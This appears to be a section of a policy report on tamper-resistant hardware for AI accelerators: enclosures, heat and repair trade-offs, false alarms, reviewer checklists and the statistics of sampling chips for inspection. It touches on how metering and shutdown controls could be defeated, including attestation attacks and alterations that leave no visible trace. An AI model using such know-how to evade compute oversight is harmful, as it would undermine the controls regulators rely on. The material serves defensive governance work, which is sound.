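Petrie and Aarne consider using an enclosure key to encrypt the accelerator's firmware. An intruder would then have a chip with no usable firmware. But if one employee of the manufacturer leaked an unencrypted copy, the operator could use it on every chip it had opened. Physically damaging the chip avoids this problem, but mistakes are much harder to undo.

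Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim for tamper evidence, comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks on nuclear material, because absolute protection against tampering is unrealistic. Tamper evidence suits usage reports but not shutdown controls.

### Heat, repairs and false alarms

Designers have decades of experience enclosing small, cool devices that hold cryptographic keys, but an Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. An enclosure between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well, while an enclosure around both the chip and the cooler has to let heat out without letting tools in. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path to the chip. For liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

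Larger enclosures are easier to design and faster to deploy, but they complicate repairs. If each accelerator has a 2% chance of failing in a year, an enclosure with 72 of them has a 77% chance of containing at least one failure. Technicians can't open the enclosure without destroying its protection. Petrie and Aarne propose including spare accelerators and leaving failed ones in place. At the same failure rate, about six of the 72 would fail over four years. Spares suit systems in which every accelerator connects through central switches, but in a grid like the one Google uses for its TPUs, a failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbors.

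O'Gara and colleagues warn that false alarms could interrupt training even if they are rare for any one chip. With 100,000 chips and a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 chips per year, an operator would have about two false alarms a week. Each would lead to an unnecessary investigation if the chips had seals, but with enclosures that destroy the chip, the operator would lose about 100 accelerators a year and many jobs would be interrupted.

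Routine maintenance can cause false alarms too. Nvidia warns that some Hopper GPUs fail attestation after a legitimate repair that permanently turns off faulty memory channels. The repair changes the chip's measurements, and older drivers don't recognize the new values. A customer can fix this by updating the driver, but a self-destruct circuit triggered by the mismatch would have destroyed a working GPU. An irreversible response should therefore depend on several sensors detecting tampering, though each extra condition gives an attacker more time.

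### What an independent reviewer should ask for

The reviewer first needs a list of every component in the trusted computing base (TCB), showing who designed it, who made it, who can update it and who can use its keys. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct much of this information for the H100 from the outside.

**Source code or formal proofs** should cover everything in the trusted computing base. The firmware inside Nvidia's GPUs is mostly closed. Nvidia publishes the source code of its kernel driver, but a good usage meter would leave the driver outside the trust boundary. Petrie and Aarne report that security logic on some of the GPU's control processors "appears to be formally verified." A reviewer would have to ask which properties Nvidia proved, because proving that a program never writes outside its own memory rules out a class of attacks but doesn't show that the program counts correctly.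 For a meter, it would be useful to prove that the total never falls, that no other code can write to it, and that the signed figure equals the total at the time of signing. Such proofs assume that the hardware works as described, as the seL4 proof did. O'Gara and colleagues think that proving everything is probably infeasible and suggest starting with the most critical components.

Certification gives some evidence about physical protection. FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys, has four security levels. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under the FIPS 140 program. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. All four protect keys, and none is an AI accelerator.

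A certificate also covers only the version of the module that the manufacturer submitted. A certified module could protect its key and still sign false totals from a meter outside its boundary. A reviewer offered a certificate for an accelerator should check whether it covers the meter, the halting circuit and the connections between them. O'Gara and colleagues propose new standards for AI hardware, based on FIPS, with regular audits.

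Attacks by outsiders test what the documents leave out. The testers need chips they are allowed to destroy, enough time, and the right to publish their results. They should report the cost of both the first successful attack and each repetition. In independent tests of accelerators, Gu and colleagues examined the H100's software interfaces, and Chuang and colleagues defeated the attestation around Nvidia's GPUs, but neither study tested whether someone could open the GPU and alter a meter. O'Gara and colleagues note that enclosure research may need the chip designers' cooperation, and that researchers without it could use programmable chips as stand-ins.

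**Imaging sampled chips** can reveal circuits that don't match the design, but only if the inspector has the design. Accelerator designs are generally trade secrets, so an outsider with excellent images of an H100 would have no published reference to compare them with. Petrie and Aarne propose a small open-source guarantee processor, which would solve this problem for the part that matters most. Imaging can still miss sabotage that changes only the silicon's impurities, which Cankaya warns about.

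### How many chips to inspect

Suppose an operator has 10,000 chips and has altered 1% of them, or 100. An inspector chooses 300 at random. Each choice has about a 99% chance of missing the altered chips, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

or about 95%. (The exact figure is slightly higher, because the inspector doesn't choose the same chip twice.)

The calculation assumes that inspection always detects an alteration. If inspectors recognize only half of the altered chips they examine, the chance of finding one falls to about 78%, and they would need to examine about 600 chips to get back to 95%. If the alteration leaves no visible trace, examining all 10,000 won't help. In the TEE.fail attack, for example, an attacker can remove the equipment after stealing the key. An inspector who arrived later would see an ordinary server, unless a seal on the memory slots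 had recorded the intrusion.

The inspector also has to keep the choice secret until the operator can no longer swap chips, so a freeze on moving hardware during the visit would help.

If someone added a back door at the factory by changing the master pattern for a chip, every chip would have it, and careful imaging of a few could reveal it. If someone altered only 1% of the production run, the inspector would again need about 300 chips. Imaging the deepest layers of a chip usually destroys it, so at an assumed price of $30,000 each, that sample would cost $9 million, excluding laboratory work. Inspectors could examine seals on hundreds of working chips and save destructive imaging for a few.
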